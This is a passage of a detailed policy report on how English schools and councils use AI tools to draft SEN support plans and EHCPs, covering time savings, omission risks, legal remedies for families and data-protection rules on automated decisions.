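### Does writing the plan help staff understand the child?

Even if a human check caught every error and biased assumption, one objection to AI drafting would remain. People often work out what they think by writing it down, so a SENCO who only corrects a draft may understand the child less well than one who wrote the plan herself.

In Module 4 of the Department for Education's course, the presenter warns new teachers that they learn to put ideas in order and anticipate misunderstandings by planning lessons, and that they may not develop these skills if AI does the thinking. The presenter also points out that marking helps teachers understand their students. A support plan requires at least as much thought about an individual child as marking does, but the course doesn't apply this argument to support plans.

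The kind of check that Filip's teacher made could be lost. She had him tested on long words only because she had to write the target herself. The gap in his plan revealed that the staff were missing information, which the tool had hidden by filling in a plausible number.

Peter Reeves is more concerned with the conversations at review meetings. He thinks they are what make a plan personal, and he wants AI to free more time for them. Amjad Ali, who leads on inclusion at Chiltern Learning Trust, agrees that AI should give staff more time for human contact, but adds that it should not replace that contact.

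Reeves's view and the argument about writing lead to different policies. If staff come to understand a child mainly by talking, a school loses little by having AI write the draft, but if they do so mainly by writing, the school loses something even when the draft is accurate. Filip's case supports both views, because his teacher found the missing test while writing and the reason for his missed sessions came out in conversation.

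The time AI saves will lead to more conversation with families only if schools use it that way. On the earlier, fairly generous estimate, AI would save about 22 minutes a plan, enough to make each family meeting much longer. But the teachers in the EEF's trial mostly used the time they saved for other tasks or to reduce their workload. A school that wants longer meetings would have to put them in the timetable.

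Drafting can probably be separated from deciding if the notes already record what the staff and family agreed, because little thinking then remains for the draft. If the AI tool is summarising a file that nobody has read, drafting also involves choosing what is important, and the reviewer sees only the result.

A trial could test this. Researchers would randomly assign teachers to write plans for real pupils themselves or to correct AI drafts. A month later, without looking at the plan, the teachers would explain what each child finds hard, why the school chose the help, and what they would try next if it failed. The researchers would also time the meetings with families, count the changes that parents and pupils made, and ask parents how well the teacher knew their child. A third group could write down the need and the target before seeing an AI draft. If that group understood the children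 as well as the teachers who wrote everything, and held longer meetings, schools could keep most of the benefit of both methods. If both AI groups knew the children less well, some of the time saved would have come from skipping necessary thinking.

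## How are councils already using AI to draft EHCPs?

Councils began drafting EHCPs with AI before the DfE advised schools on using it for their much smaller part in the process. One company says teams in 25 councils used its drafting tool in the last school year, and other councils are testing tools or using rival products. The tools probably save caseworkers some time on each plan, though less than the suppliers' highest figures suggest. There is very little public evidence on how often they leave out or describe vaguely the help a child is supposed to get.

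### The first attempt

In December 2018, four years before ChatGPT, a government fund for council technology gave £99,000 to a project on using AI to help produce EHCPs. Ealing led it, with Staffordshire and Suffolk as partners. According to Local Digital's *Using Analytics and AI to aid the production of EHCPs*, the project aimed to make the process simpler, faster and cheaper. The bid, also published by Local Digital, described a system that would interpret a child's assessments and propose a plan, including the resources needed to deliver it. A "human in the loop" would then apply their expertise.

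That goes well beyond drafting. The team read 95 children's files and sorted the children into nine groups, each with its typical outcomes and support. One group of 14 children, mostly of nursery and primary age, had speech and language needs and found social interaction hard. Their usual support was a special school or similar, one-to-one help and sensory activities. Councils now say, more modestly, that their tools organise what professionals have already recommended for one child.

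The project's best-known result is a saving of about 25%. In London Borough of Ealing's *Producing Education Health & Care Plans Using AI* (2019), the team put this at more than £60 million a year nationally, or £420,000 for an average council. Two education barristers, de Coverley and Hirschmann (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans*, were still quoting the estimate six years later. But it was a target that the team fed into a cost model, and they left checking it to a later pilot, which they priced at £1.4 million. The model appears in Local Digital's *Producing EHCPs Using AI & Analytics* (2019):

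| Who does the work | Days per assessment | Cost | Assumed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council co-ordinator | 8 | £1,928 | 30% |
| Specialists, such as therapists | 10 | £3,109 | 25% |
| Decision panel | 0.25 | £438 | 0% |

More than half of the savings would have come from specialists' time. A tool used only after specialists have sent in their reports can't produce any of those savings.

The team also assumed that a quarter less work would shorten a 26-week process to 19 weeks. But the work in the table adds up to about 18 days, so most of the 26 weeks must be spent waiting, and cutting the work by a quarter would save only about five days. Suffolk told the team that its delays came mainly from a shortage of school places and late health reports. Ealing added two staff, at a cost of £90,000, and changed how it managed the work. These changes cut its average from 28 weeks in mid-2018 to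 21 in April 2019, the same seven-week reduction that the project hoped to get from AI.

### From pilots to everyday use

Language models made possible a different kind of tool that could read mixed documents and write the plan in ordinary prose. GovMetric's *Revolutionising EHCPs with AI* (2024) announced one called EHCP+, which the consultancy Outcomes Matter was developing with a panel of council experts. It was meant to take less than a minute to combine what families, schools and health professionals had sent. The MJ, a magazine for council managers, reported that the firm was starting pilots of the tool with several councils and looking for more.

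Two BBC reports in May 2025 drew wider attention to the practice. In one, BBC News' *AI speeding up special educational needs reports*, Stoke-on-Trent City Council said that staff upload the professionals' reports and the software puts the information into the plan. The council issued 43% of its EHCPs on time in 2023–24, and its provisional figure for April 2025 was 83%.

AI can hardly explain most of that jump. The council had also recruited more educational psychologists, changed how it processed applications and stepped up early help to reduce demand. Four months later, Stoke-on-Trent City Council's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance SEND Services in Stoke-on-Trent* (2025) still described the AI project as an "early-stage pilot".

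Somerset was at an earlier stage. BBC News' *Council trialling AI for special needs reports* covered the council's trial of AI for first drafts, and a council spokesperson told Lepone (2025) that Somerset would never write EHCPs "simply using AI alone". Somerset Council's *Education, Health and Care Plan Digital Assistant AI Tool*, updated in May 2026, says the tool has had "extensive testing" and helps staff to process information, but gives no test results. The council's factsheet, *Improving Education, Health and Care Plan processes*, updated in July 2026, says the tool is still being tested and is not live. It is hard to tell from these documents how far the trial has got, and a parent who read both might not know whether AI had helped to draft their child's plan.

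The largest figures come from Agilisys, an IT company that supplies one of the main tools. Agilisys (2026) reports that teams in 25 councils used its tool 6,939 times between September 2025 and July 2026. The company counts each use as another child supported, which would overstate the number of children if caseworkers sometimes ran the same case twice. Even if every use was for a different child, the total would equal only about 6% of the new plans that councils issued in 2025. Agilisys has competitors, including Invision360 and Imosphere, so the true share of AI-drafted plans is probably higher, but there seems to be no official count.

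### How much time do the tools save?

In *EHCP Agent*, Agilisys reports that more than 40 councils have signed up for the tool, though they may not all be using it. The company says the tool cuts drafting time by 75% on average, and claims it has returned more than 17,000 hours to staff, supported 7,000 children and saved £5 million.

These numbers don't fit together well. Seventeen thousand hours shared among 7,000 children is about 2.4 hours each. The company's savings calculator starts from eight hours to draft a plan, and 75% of that would be six hours. The £5 million is even harder to explain, because it works out at nearly £300 an hour, while a council co-ordinator cost £241 a day in the 2019 cost model. Agilisys may have counted other savings or future years, but it doesn't say so beside the figures.

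In one testimonial, a SEND lead who used to need about a day for each plan reports now managing "two or even three a day". When Northumberland adopted the tool, Agilisys reported that the council's team had produced more than 30 plans in a six-week trial. Such trials may overstate the tool's benefits, because Agilisys suggests running them with two to six "named champions", who are presumably keener than their colleagues.

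If AI saved six hours on each plan, a council that drafts 500 plans a year would gain 3,000 hours, or roughly two full-time caseworkers. If it saved 2.4 hours on each, the council would gain less than one caseworker. The extra time could still make a difference where families are waiting for someone to write up a finished assessment, and Ealing's experience suggests that two more people can help a lot. It would help much less where families are waiting for a psychologist. In Staffordshire, the wait for the council to allocate a psychologist had reached six months before the service eliminated that wait this year, according to Staffordshire County Council's *Staffordshire clears backlog of SEND pupils awaiting education psychology assessments*.

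### What happens to the reports

The tools follow roughly the same steps:

1. The caseworker, who is the council officer drafting the plan, uploads the reports from the school, the family and the professionals.
2. The software picks out statements about the child's needs, the outcomes people want and the help they recommend.
3. It places each statement in the matching section of the council's template, with needs in section B and educational provision in section F. Agilisys' tool also attaches a reference to the source of each line.
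4. The caseworker checks the draft, corrects it and approves it, and the council sends it to the family.

The second step is harder than it looks. The Ealing team found that a single case could include letters, emails, scanned reports, checklists and notes of phone calls. Only some professionals stated the hours of support, and professionals used many names for similar help.

Take the nine-year-old girl with a language difficulty from earlier sections, and suppose her council has agreed to assess her. Her speech therapist recommends three 45-minute sessions a week with a trained assistant, and wants to see the girl herself each term. The educational psychologist thinks a small group would suit her, while the school thinks she needs one-to-one help. An AI draft could go wrong in several ways:

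| In the reports | In the draft | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Three 45-minute sessions a week | "Regular language sessions" | A true sentence with a correct reference |
| The therapist will see her each term | Nothing | No line to check |
| A small group, or one-to-one help | "Individual or small-group support as appropriate" | A sensible compromise |
| A need recorded two years ago | The same need in the present tense | A clear description |

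Three 45-minute sessions a week come to about 85 hours over a 38-week school year. "Regular" sessions could mean one a fortnight, which is about 14 hours a year. With that wording, the girl could get about 71 fewer hours of help a year without the council clearly being in breach.

Imosphere warns particularly about conflicting advice. In its example, one professional writes that a child can work independently for about 20 minutes, and another writes that the child needs constant prompting. A general-purpose model might merge the two into "X can work independently with appropriate adult support", and the caseworker would not know there was a disagreement to settle. Imosphere sells a specialist product, so it has a reason to criticise general ones. But the problem is easy to test for, and the company suggests asking any supplier to run a live case in which the buyer already knows the advice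 conflicts.

References to the source documents help caseworkers catch invented facts, but they are much less useful for catching omissions, because a missing recommendation has no reference to check. Even if a tool keeps 98% of recommendations, about one child in three would lose at least one, assuming each child's reports contain 20 recommendations and each is equally likely to go missing.

In Stoke-on-Trent, the caseworker goes back through each report to look for anything the AI has misunderstood. This is the right check for omissions, but it requires reading everything, which must use up some of the time saved. Agilisys describes its product as "not a generic speed-up that still needs manual compliance checking", which is hard to reconcile with its assurance that a person checks every draft. The company is now preparing a second version to handle complex cases more reliably and to link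 needs, outcomes and provision more closely. Those are sensible priorities, and they suggest that the first version has been weakest in these areas.

A council could measure all this fairly cheaply by having an experienced officer go through 50 finished cases, list every recommendation in the reports, and count how many reached the AI draft with their hours and frequency intact. It should do the same for plans that people drafted unaided, because people also leave out recommendations or details.

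### The case for using AI anyway

The strongest argument for AI drafting is that the present system serves many children badly. Families in Somerset waited an average of 32 weeks over the past year, 12 more than the law normally allows, after a 40% rise in the cases the council accepted for assessment. A child whose plan is three months late may go without the extra help for those three months. If AI gets a decent plan to the family sooner, a few awkward sentences may be acceptable, provided someone corrects the ones in section F.

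Human-written plans are also uneven. The Children's Commissioner's *An inconsistent approach to SEND* (2022) examined about 650 EHCPs from two councils and found that practice varied. The Ealing team had already seen this in its 95 files. Only some plans specified weekly hours, and some gave no outcomes or confused them with support. Many used stock phrases that would suit almost any child, such as one about meeting the child's "long term aspirations for learning, good health, relationships and independence".

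According to SEND Network's *Improving EHCP Quality*, which promotes an AI product, more than two-thirds of the plans reviewed in a DfE improvement programme lacked personal detail and fell short of the code of practice.

AI could help with some of this. A tool can check every plan for needs in section B that have no matching provision in section F. It can also reject vague terms such as "regular" and prompt the caseworker for a number. But if the therapist never recorded how many sessions the child needs, the tool can't properly supply the figure, and someone has to ring the therapist. Somerset expects its assistant to make plans "of a reliable quality, every time", but the layout is the easiest part for the software to make reliable.

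### Objections from parents and lawyers

Parents' representatives have been more cautious than hostile. Ruth Hobbs, chief executive of Somerset Parent Carer Forum, told BBC News that more time face to face with families "has to be a good thing", but she worried about what would happen to vulnerable children's data.

Somerset says the information stays in a controlled system, never goes to outside companies and does not train AI models. By contrast, Islington Council's *EHCP Plus privacy notice*, written for a trial, allows the council to share data with its supplier Agilisys. The data can include the child's name, address, date of birth, gender, health and ethnic origin. Islington deletes it manually once the plan is drafted, and has all of it deleted within 30 days of the contract ending.

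A council needs most of those details for the final plan, but it could remove the name, sex and ethnicity before drafting and restore them afterwards, as Filip's school did with his name. This would take some effort with a bundle of scanned reports.

Like Ariana Aboulafia, who writes about American plans, de Coverley and Hirschmann doubt that AI suits a document meant for one child, and think it is unlikely to make all the "fine-tuned decisions" an EHCP requires. They also worry that staff will stop thinking through the evidence themselves, and expect families to bring court challenges. They would still welcome tools that councils introduce carefully, since more funding seems unlikely.

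Madeline Cassidy, chief executive of the legal charity IPSEA, has raised a similar concern about the wider reforms. She objected to proposals that sort children into "complex" and "non-complex" groups instead of looking at each child's needs, which the law requires. She wasn't talking about AI, but her argument would apply strongly to a tool like the 2019 prototype, which linked support to groups of similar children, and only weakly to one that accurately copies a therapist's recommendation.

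Suppliers reply that people still make the decisions. SEND Network's *What Generative AI doesn't do in EHCP development* says that professionals carry out every assessment as before and that each draft is only a starting point. In Plymouth, where the council was considering using AI for drafting, transformation manager Peter Honeywell told councillors that it might do 80% of the work on a first draft without replacing anyone's judgement, according to *Jobs will not be cut*. This is reassuring if the reviewer has time to exercise that judgement. A caseworker who used to write one plan a day and now approves three has less time to think about each child, even though the software does most of the writing.

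Councils and suppliers also promise the same saved hours twice, telling families that caseworkers will have more time for them and finance directors that the council will make savings. North Somerset faced a 95% rise in demand for EHCPs and, Agilisys says, introduced the tool across its service without adding staff. That may have been the best choice available, but much of the time saved must have gone on extra plans rather than longer conversations with families.

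Families can also check the draft themselves before it becomes final. A parent who compares section F with the therapist's report can spot that "three 45-minute sessions" has become "regular". Some parents may use AI to help, and the barristers mention a chatbot called SpektraBot that guides families through the SEND system. But the Ealing research found that drafts were hard to understand, and parents often needed a professional to explain them. This check works best for confident parents with time to do it, so councils shouldn't rely on it.

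### Are the rules looser for councils than for schools?

The May 2026 guidance is for school and college staff, and the DfE does not appear to have published similar guidance on AI for council officers who draft EHCPs. De Coverley and Hirschmann thought in July 2025 that such guidance "may well be produced".

Ministers' answers since then have not filled the gap. In Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), the minister Olivia Bailey referred to several documents "relevant to local authorities", but they concern technology in schools. Another written answer, published by UK Parliament, on AI for children with SEND refers to support for schools and colleges. The DfE monitors how councils carry out their EHCP duties, regardless of how they write the plans. Georgia Gould, another minister, said in Parallel Parliament's *Special Educational Needs* (2026) that the department and NHS England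 challenge weak areas, including after Ofsted inspections.

| | Schools | Councils |
|---|---|---|
| DfE advice on drafting with AI | The May 2026 guidance | Apparently none |
| AI first drafts of statutory documents | Only with significant professional review | No specific national rule, though councils promise a human check |
| AI deciding provision | Not appropriate | No specific national rule, though Somerset rules it out |
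| Children's data | Data protection law, plus advice to remove names | Data protection law |
| Vague wording about support | Poor practice in a support plan | Contrary to the rule that section F must be specific |

So a council has more freedom than a school in how it drafts, but tighter limits on what it may issue. In practice, councils' promises are close to the DfE's rules for schools. But Somerset could drop its promise about provision without departing from any national advice on AI, whereas a school that let AI decide provision would be ignoring the DfE's guidance.

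The gap also affects what schools send. A SENCO might use AI to condense a therapist's report into the school's advice and review the result carefully, in line with the guidance. The council's software might then condense that advice again. The school's review can't catch errors in the second summary, and the council officer may not know there was a first one. The officer can check the therapist's report if it is in the bundle, but if the school sent only its summary, a lost detail may be impossible to trace.

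### The separate row about local reform plans

In October 2026 people began arguing about a different kind of AI-written plan, the Local SEND Reform Plans that councils had drawn up for the government. In *The AI-generated Local SEND Reform Plans that will dictate local SEND provision*, Matt Keer (2026) warned of "huge hidden risks" in these documents. Keer writes for Special Needs Jungle, a news and opinion site about children with SEND.

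Local SEND reform plans cover a whole area, not individual children. Hackney Council's *Local SEND reform plan* describes a three-year roadmap for the area, from 2026 to 2029, prepared with the local NHS. *Expert staff shortages are key threat to £1.8bn SEND reform plans* (Booth and Lucas, 2026) reports that councils submitted drafts in June, and that a council whose plan is approved has 90% of its SEND deficit written off. *Councils told to have another go at SEND reform plans* (Lucas, 2026) reports that eight councils had their plans deferred and had to resubmit them in November.

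Similar wording across these documents would be weak evidence that AI wrote them. The government gave councils a common framework and asked each area to list five risks and explain how it would reduce them, so the answers would look alike even if people wrote them all. Keer told Booth and Lucas that he expected the government to use the plans' targets "as a stick to suppress demand" for EHCPs, a criticism that applies whether or not councils used AI. The DfE replied that growth in EHCPs should slow because more children will get help in mainstream schools.

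Some families also distrust the use of AI elsewhere in the reforms. In *Could using AI to filter Government consultation responses lead to "algorithmic silencing"* (Tirraoro, 2026), a mother with ADHD worries that software used to analyse consultation responses could drown out people like her. Her worry resembles the one about EHCPs, since in both cases a summary can lose the unusual detail that made someone write.

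A mistake in an area strategy could affect how many children get an EHCP, though it can't remove a therapy session from section F of a child's plan. Solihull wants schools to submit 20% fewer EHCP requests by 2029, and Wigan wants 85% of its assessments to lead to an EHCP, down from 97%. Wigan warned the DfE that its plan carried a legal risk, because the 2014 Act still determines which children qualify.

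## Who is responsible if an AI-drafted plan is wrong?

A school is responsible for its support plans and a council for its EHCPs, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. Neither can transfer that responsibility to a software company. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the data protection regulator similarly warned businesses in October that they stay responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts by itself. A school might get money back from a vendor that broke its contract, but that would not reduce the school's responsibility to the child.

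What a family can do about a mistake depends mostly on which document it is in. Two invented cases show the difference.

### A support plan that leaves out a known need

Suppose Filip, the imaginary nine-year-old who reads slowly, also has a permanent hearing loss. According to a letter in his file, staff should seat him near the front and use a radio aid, which sends the teacher's voice from a microphone to a receiver in his ear. When he moves up to Year 6, the SENCO uses an AI tool to condense the whole file into a new support plan. The draft covers his reading well but omits his hearing loss, and she approves it after a quick look. His new teacher relies on the plan, seats him at the back and never switches on the microphone, which his parents discover at half-term.

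The school's best-endeavours duty depends on Filip's needs, so the omission from his plan doesn't reduce it. The duty falls on the governing body or academy trust, not on the SENCO personally. The school could say that it made one honest mistake and corrected it the day his parents rang, and that might be enough. Its case would be weaker if nobody ever checked AI drafts against pupils' files.

The Equality Act 2010 is more useful to the parents because it gives them a claim they can take to a tribunal. The Act defines a disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities, and "substantial" only means more than minor or trivial. Filip's hearing loss would very probably qualify. The school must then take reasonable steps to avoid putting him at a substantial disadvantage, including by providing aids such as the microphone. Moving his chair and switching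 on the microphone are clearly reasonable steps, and the school can't plausibly say it didn't know about his hearing loss, since the letter was in its file. The breach would be the school's failure to make these adjustments for a half-term. If the teacher had remembered the hearing loss and seated him at the front anyway, the faulty plan would probably not support a claim.

Parents bring disability discrimination claims against schools in the SEND Tribunal, normally within six months. The Tribunal can order an apology, staff training or a change of policy, but not compensation. Claims about race or sex go to the county court, which can award damages. A family who thought an AI tool had given their child less help because of ethnicity would therefore sue there, but would struggle to prove the claim from one plan.

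Most parents would start with the school's complaints procedure, which usually goes from an informal talk to a formal complaint and then a panel. If that fails, they can go to the DfE, which mainly looks at whether the school handled the complaint properly. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about councils, generally can't look at what happens inside a school. Asking the SENCO to correct the plan is quicker than any of these routes.

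Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could ask how the mistake happened, but it doesn't settle individual disputes. Inspectors consider AI where it affects children, but they don't inspect it as a separate topic or judge the tools themselves (Ofsted, 2025). They may ask leaders how they weighed the risks of bias and data misuse, and how they spot new problems. In one of Ofsted's examples, a council uses AI to summarise child protection conferences, and inspectors may ask how it makes sure the summaries are accurate. A head could expect a similar question about a support plan. But inspectors don't have to look for AI use, so an inspection might not uncover a weak checking process. Third Space Learning's *Ofsted Inspections and AI* notes that the September 2026 inspection toolkit doesn't mention AI.

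### An EHCP that leaves out recommended provision

In the second case, the speech therapist for the nine-year-old girl with a language difficulty recommends three 45-minute sessions a week with a trained assistant. The council's AI draft omits them from section F, and the caseworker approves it. The family has several possible remedies, which suit different stages:

| Route | When it fits | What it can achieve |
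|---|---|---|
| Comments on the draft | Before the council issues the final plan | The council puts the sessions back |
| SEND Tribunal | The final plan omits the sessions | An order to amend the plan |
| Ombudsman | The plan lists the sessions but she doesn't get them | A recommended apology, payment or change of practice |
| Judicial review | The council acted unlawfully and no other remedy is adequate | A court order to decide again or perform a duty |

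Mistakes are by far the easiest to fix at the draft stage, but parents then end up doing the council's checking, usually with no redress for the effort. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Cambridgeshire County Council (25 016 226)* (2026), a man complained that he had to correct inaccurate drafts of a relative's plan himself. The Ombudsman upheld his complaint about delay but found too little evidence of fault over the drafts, because the council had worked with him to get the final version right. In *London Borough of Ealing (24 010 964)* (2025), however, the Ombudsman found the council at fault after a complaint that covered an incorrect draft, missing medical information, delay and support that the child never received.

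If the final plan still lacks the sessions, the parents can appeal to the Tribunal. They normally have two months from the council's decision letter, or one month from the certificate showing that they have considered mediation, whichever is later. The Tribunal looks at the evidence afresh and decides what section F should say. It doesn't need to know whether the omission came from a language model, a caseworker's mistake or a deliberate attempt to save money, so the therapist's report is much better evidence than anything about the software.

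The weakness of this route is the wait, because the council's absolute duty covers only what the plan specifies. Until someone amends the plan, the council has no duty under it to provide the missing sessions. The Tribunal can't compensate the girl for them afterwards, and the Ombudsman usually can't either. In *Derby City Council (24 006 025)* (2025), the Ombudsman treated education that a child had missed during an appeal as outside its powers. If the AI draft had instead turned three sessions into five and nobody had noticed, the council would have to provide five until it lawfully amended the plan.

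The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman leaves disputes about a plan's contents to the Tribunal. It declined one in *Norfolk County Council (25 020 763)* (2026) because the parent could reasonably have appealed. In *Liverpool City Council (25 001 561)* it was willing to consider whether a council had delivered the provision in the plan. So if the girl's plan did list her sessions but the council's software left them off the instructions to her school, her parents could complain. They wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless, because the Ombudsman treats "service failure" as a factual question about what happened and can find fault despite a council's best efforts. The payments it recommends can be significant. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman recommends £11,000 payout* describes a London borough that did not ensure a young person received the provision in their plan.

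### The barristers' argument about public law

The barristers de Coverley and Hirschmann argued in July 2025 that AI drafting could give families grounds for judicial review, a High Court claim about how a public body made its decision. They see a real risk of officials "fettering their discretion or not applying their mind to material evidence".

A caseworker using an AI draft can make two separate legal errors. Parliament gave councils the job of judging what each child needs, and an official fetters that discretion by treating something else, such as a fixed policy or a computer's output, as settling the matter. A caseworker makes this error if she believes she may not depart from the draft. The other error is to ignore evidence that the official had to consider. A caseworker who never opened the therapist's report makes this second error, even if she felt free to change the draft.

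De Coverley and Hirschmann think it "inevitable" that families will bring such challenges where councils generate EHCPs without adequate human oversight. They compare this use of AI with the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020 after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. De Coverley took part in the litigation against that algorithm, which the government dropped within days of the A-level results.

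The comparison is imperfect because Ofqual's algorithm set grades for a whole year group by a published method, so everyone knew where the results came from. With an EHCP, the council will say that a caseworker made the decision, and the family has to show that she didn't really make it. Useful evidence might include a log showing that she approved the plan four minutes after the software produced it, or a final plan that repeats an obvious mistake from the draft.

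Even with good evidence, judicial review would be a poor way to get the girl's missing sessions. Claimants need the court's permission and must act promptly, within three months at most. Judges usually refuse to hear a case when the claimant could have appealed to a tribunal. They also normally refuse a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error. If a family wins, the court may simply send the decision back to the same council, whereas the Tribunal can order the sessions.

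The argument is stronger against a council's whole system. If a council told caseworkers to approve AI drafts without opening the reports, or gave them too many cases to do otherwise, a judicial review could stop the practice, while separate appeals would only correct one plan at a time.

### Has a case turned on AI yet?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known Tribunal, court or Ombudsman decision that depended on a school's or council's use of AI in a plan. The Ombudsman mentions AI in *Sandwell Metropolitan Borough Council (25 011 296)*, but only because the complainant had used it to help write her letters.

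An absence of published rulings on errors in AI-drafted plans wouldn't show that the plans are accurate. The SEND Tribunal sits in private and doesn't publish most of its first-level decisions. Many families won't know that AI drafted their child's plan, and those who do have little reason to raise it in an appeal, because they can win by showing what the child needs.

### When is a signed plan an automated decision?

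Data protection law has extra rules for important decisions that people leave to computers. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote these rules for decisions made from 5 February 2026 onwards, and the older rules still govern earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

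The rules apply to a "significant decision", meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, if it was made with "no meaningful human involvement". The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human review it if they ask. If the decision uses special category data, such as health information, the organisation also needs either the person's explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest. If it relies on public interest, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

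The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement, though ministers can do so in regulations. The fullest account is in the regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system and its limits, consider the information behind the decision, and have the authority to change the result. They should review every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how they were involved.

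For an EHCP, those tests would probably give these answers:

| What the caseworker does | Meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Compares the draft with the reports and corrects it | Yes |
| Reads the draft but none of the reports | Doubtful, since she hasn't considered the evidence |
| Properly checks one draft in ten | Only for that one |
| Approves the draft unread | No |
| Reads it carefully after the council has issued the final plan | No, because the decision has already taken effect |

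The ICO's guidance on automated decisions may still change. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March 2026 and intends it to inform a statutory code on AI. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The regulator still called the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November.

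Approving the girl's plan is clearly a significant decision, because Section F fixes what the council must legally provide. If the caseworker approved it unread, the council might argue that the software decided nothing, because the professionals chose the provision and the tool only copied it. This argument has some force if the tool copies every recommendation, since the ICO does not count simply applying a rule that a person has already set as making a decision. But if the tool summarises several reports and leaves one recommendation out, it has in effect decided what the child gets. Nor would it help the council that the caseworker uploaded the reports, because the draft guidance doesn't treat entering data as involvement in the decision.

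The plan would also draw on health information, so the tighter limits apply. The council could argue that the law requires it to prepare the plan and that doing so serves a substantial public interest, and this argument might succeed. But it would still have to tell the parents that no person had meaningfully taken the decision, and a council that approves plans without reading them will almost certainly have told them that someone had.

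A support plan that nobody has read is harder to classify. It has no direct legal effect, and if staff and parents had already agreed on the help, people made the decision and the tool only recorded it. But in Filip's case the tool selected what to keep from a file, and he lost support he needed to follow lessons. The ICO lists access to education among the things a significant decision can affect, and notes that children may feel the effects more. A school would be unwise to assume its plans fall outside the rules.

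Human checks that are only nominal seem to be common elsewhere. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also found that many employers who use automated tools in recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the law firm Shoosmiths and LOTI, London councils' technology and innovation office, points out that public bodies can also have duties to explain and review decisions that fall outside these rules.

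### Do parents have to be told, and what can they see?

No law appears to require a plan to state that AI drafted it. A privacy notice that covers the tool may be legally enough, although the DfE advises schools to acknowledge AI use. A parent may therefore have been adequately notified, in law, by a web page they never read, even if nobody mentioned AI at a meeting.

Organisations have a stronger duty to explain solely automated decisions. Under the ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), they must explain the logic involved and the likely consequences in plain language, adapted to the child's age if the explanation is for a child. They must do this when they first collect the information, when someone asks for their data, and when they make the decision.

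Parents who want to know more can ask for several things:

- **The child's personal data.** A subject access request, which a parent can usually make for a young child, covers notes, prompts and drafts about the child if the organisation still has them. The normal deadline is one month.
- **The school record.** Parents at council-maintained schools can also ask for their child's educational record, usually within 15 school days.
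- **Documents about the tool.** A freedom of information request can ask for the data protection impact assessment, the supplier contract and any accuracy tests, though the organisation may withhold commercially sensitive parts.

The professional advice in section K is the most useful material for checking an EHCP, and parents already have it. They can compare it with section F without knowing anything about the software.

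Schools and councils have good privacy reasons to delete old drafts, but doing so can remove the best evidence of whether anyone corrected the AI's work. A short record of who checked the draft, which reports they used to check it, and what they changed would mostly solve this without keeping another copy of the child's history.

A family who can't get an answer can complain first to the organisation and then to the regulator. The statutory process for complaining to the organisation began on 19 June 2026 (Travers Smith, *UK's data protection reforms take effect*). The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman usually sends complaints about subject access requests to the regulator.

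### Parents use AI as well

Schools increasingly receive complaints that AI helped to write. *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*, in Schools Week, cites Teacher Tapp data suggesting that 61% of heads have noticed this. Estimates of the growth are less reliable. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that acts for schools and councils, reported from its spring 2026 survey that 45% of school leaders had seen an increase in complaints that looked AI-written. Another of the firm's pages, *School leaders navigate SEND reform*, gives the figure as 90%. The firm may have confused this with the share of leaders who said parents were escalating complaints faster, which was also 90%. The leaders were guessing from the style of the letters whether AI had been used.

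Lawyers mostly complain that parents' AI-generated letters are too long and get the law wrong. Stone King's *Parental complaints* (2026) describes letters full of irrelevant and sometimes non-existent statutes, which schools then pay solicitors to check. CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* also describes complaints that are confident but inaccurate, and notes that a complaints guide from the charity Parentkind and the DfE tells parents to use AI "with caution".

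These mistakes can hurt the family too. Browne Jacobson's *AI in the courtroom* describes a claimant without a lawyer who used AI to value a claim at more than £150,000. The two sides were too far apart to settle, and the claimant eventually won less than a tenth of that sum. The firm also describes *KDY v Langham* (2026), in which the High Court struck out a claim of 1,009 paragraphs over 300 pages against schools and a council. The firm sees signs of AI in claims like that one, but nobody in the case admitted using it.

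These firms mostly hear from schools and councils, usually once a dispute has gone badly. They are less likely to hear about parents who ask a chatbot what section F means and then send a polite, accurate email. The Sandwell complainant needed help with reading and answering letters, and the relative she relied on wasn't always available. Someone like her may be able to complain only with AI's help.

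A chatbot can easily get the legal difference between the two kinds of plan wrong. It might tell Filip's parents that the school has an absolute duty to deliver his support plan, when only councils have that duty, and only for EHCPs. The school could be right to reject that argument and still be wrong about his hearing loss, so staff need to look for the real complaint in a badly argued letter. Parents can help by attaching the audiologist's letter and saying in two lines what the plan left out.

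## What changes if support plans become a legal duty?

Under the May 2026 guidance, schools can use AI fairly freely to draft support plans, but should carry out "significant professional review" when AI helps to write a statutory document. The government has proposed to make support plans a legal duty, probably from September 2029, so they would then fall under both rules. If the wording stays the same, schools would have to carry out significant reviews of up to 1.9 million more documents a year, and in many schools this could take more time than AI drafting saves.

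### The proposed Individual Support Plan

The schools white paper of 23 February 2026 proposed a duty for schools and colleges to produce an Individual Support Plan (ISP) for any child or young person with SEND. The Department for Education's *SEND reform* (2026), a consultation document published the same day, gives the fullest account of the proposal. The department has not yet worked out how the duty would apply to private nurseries and childminders.

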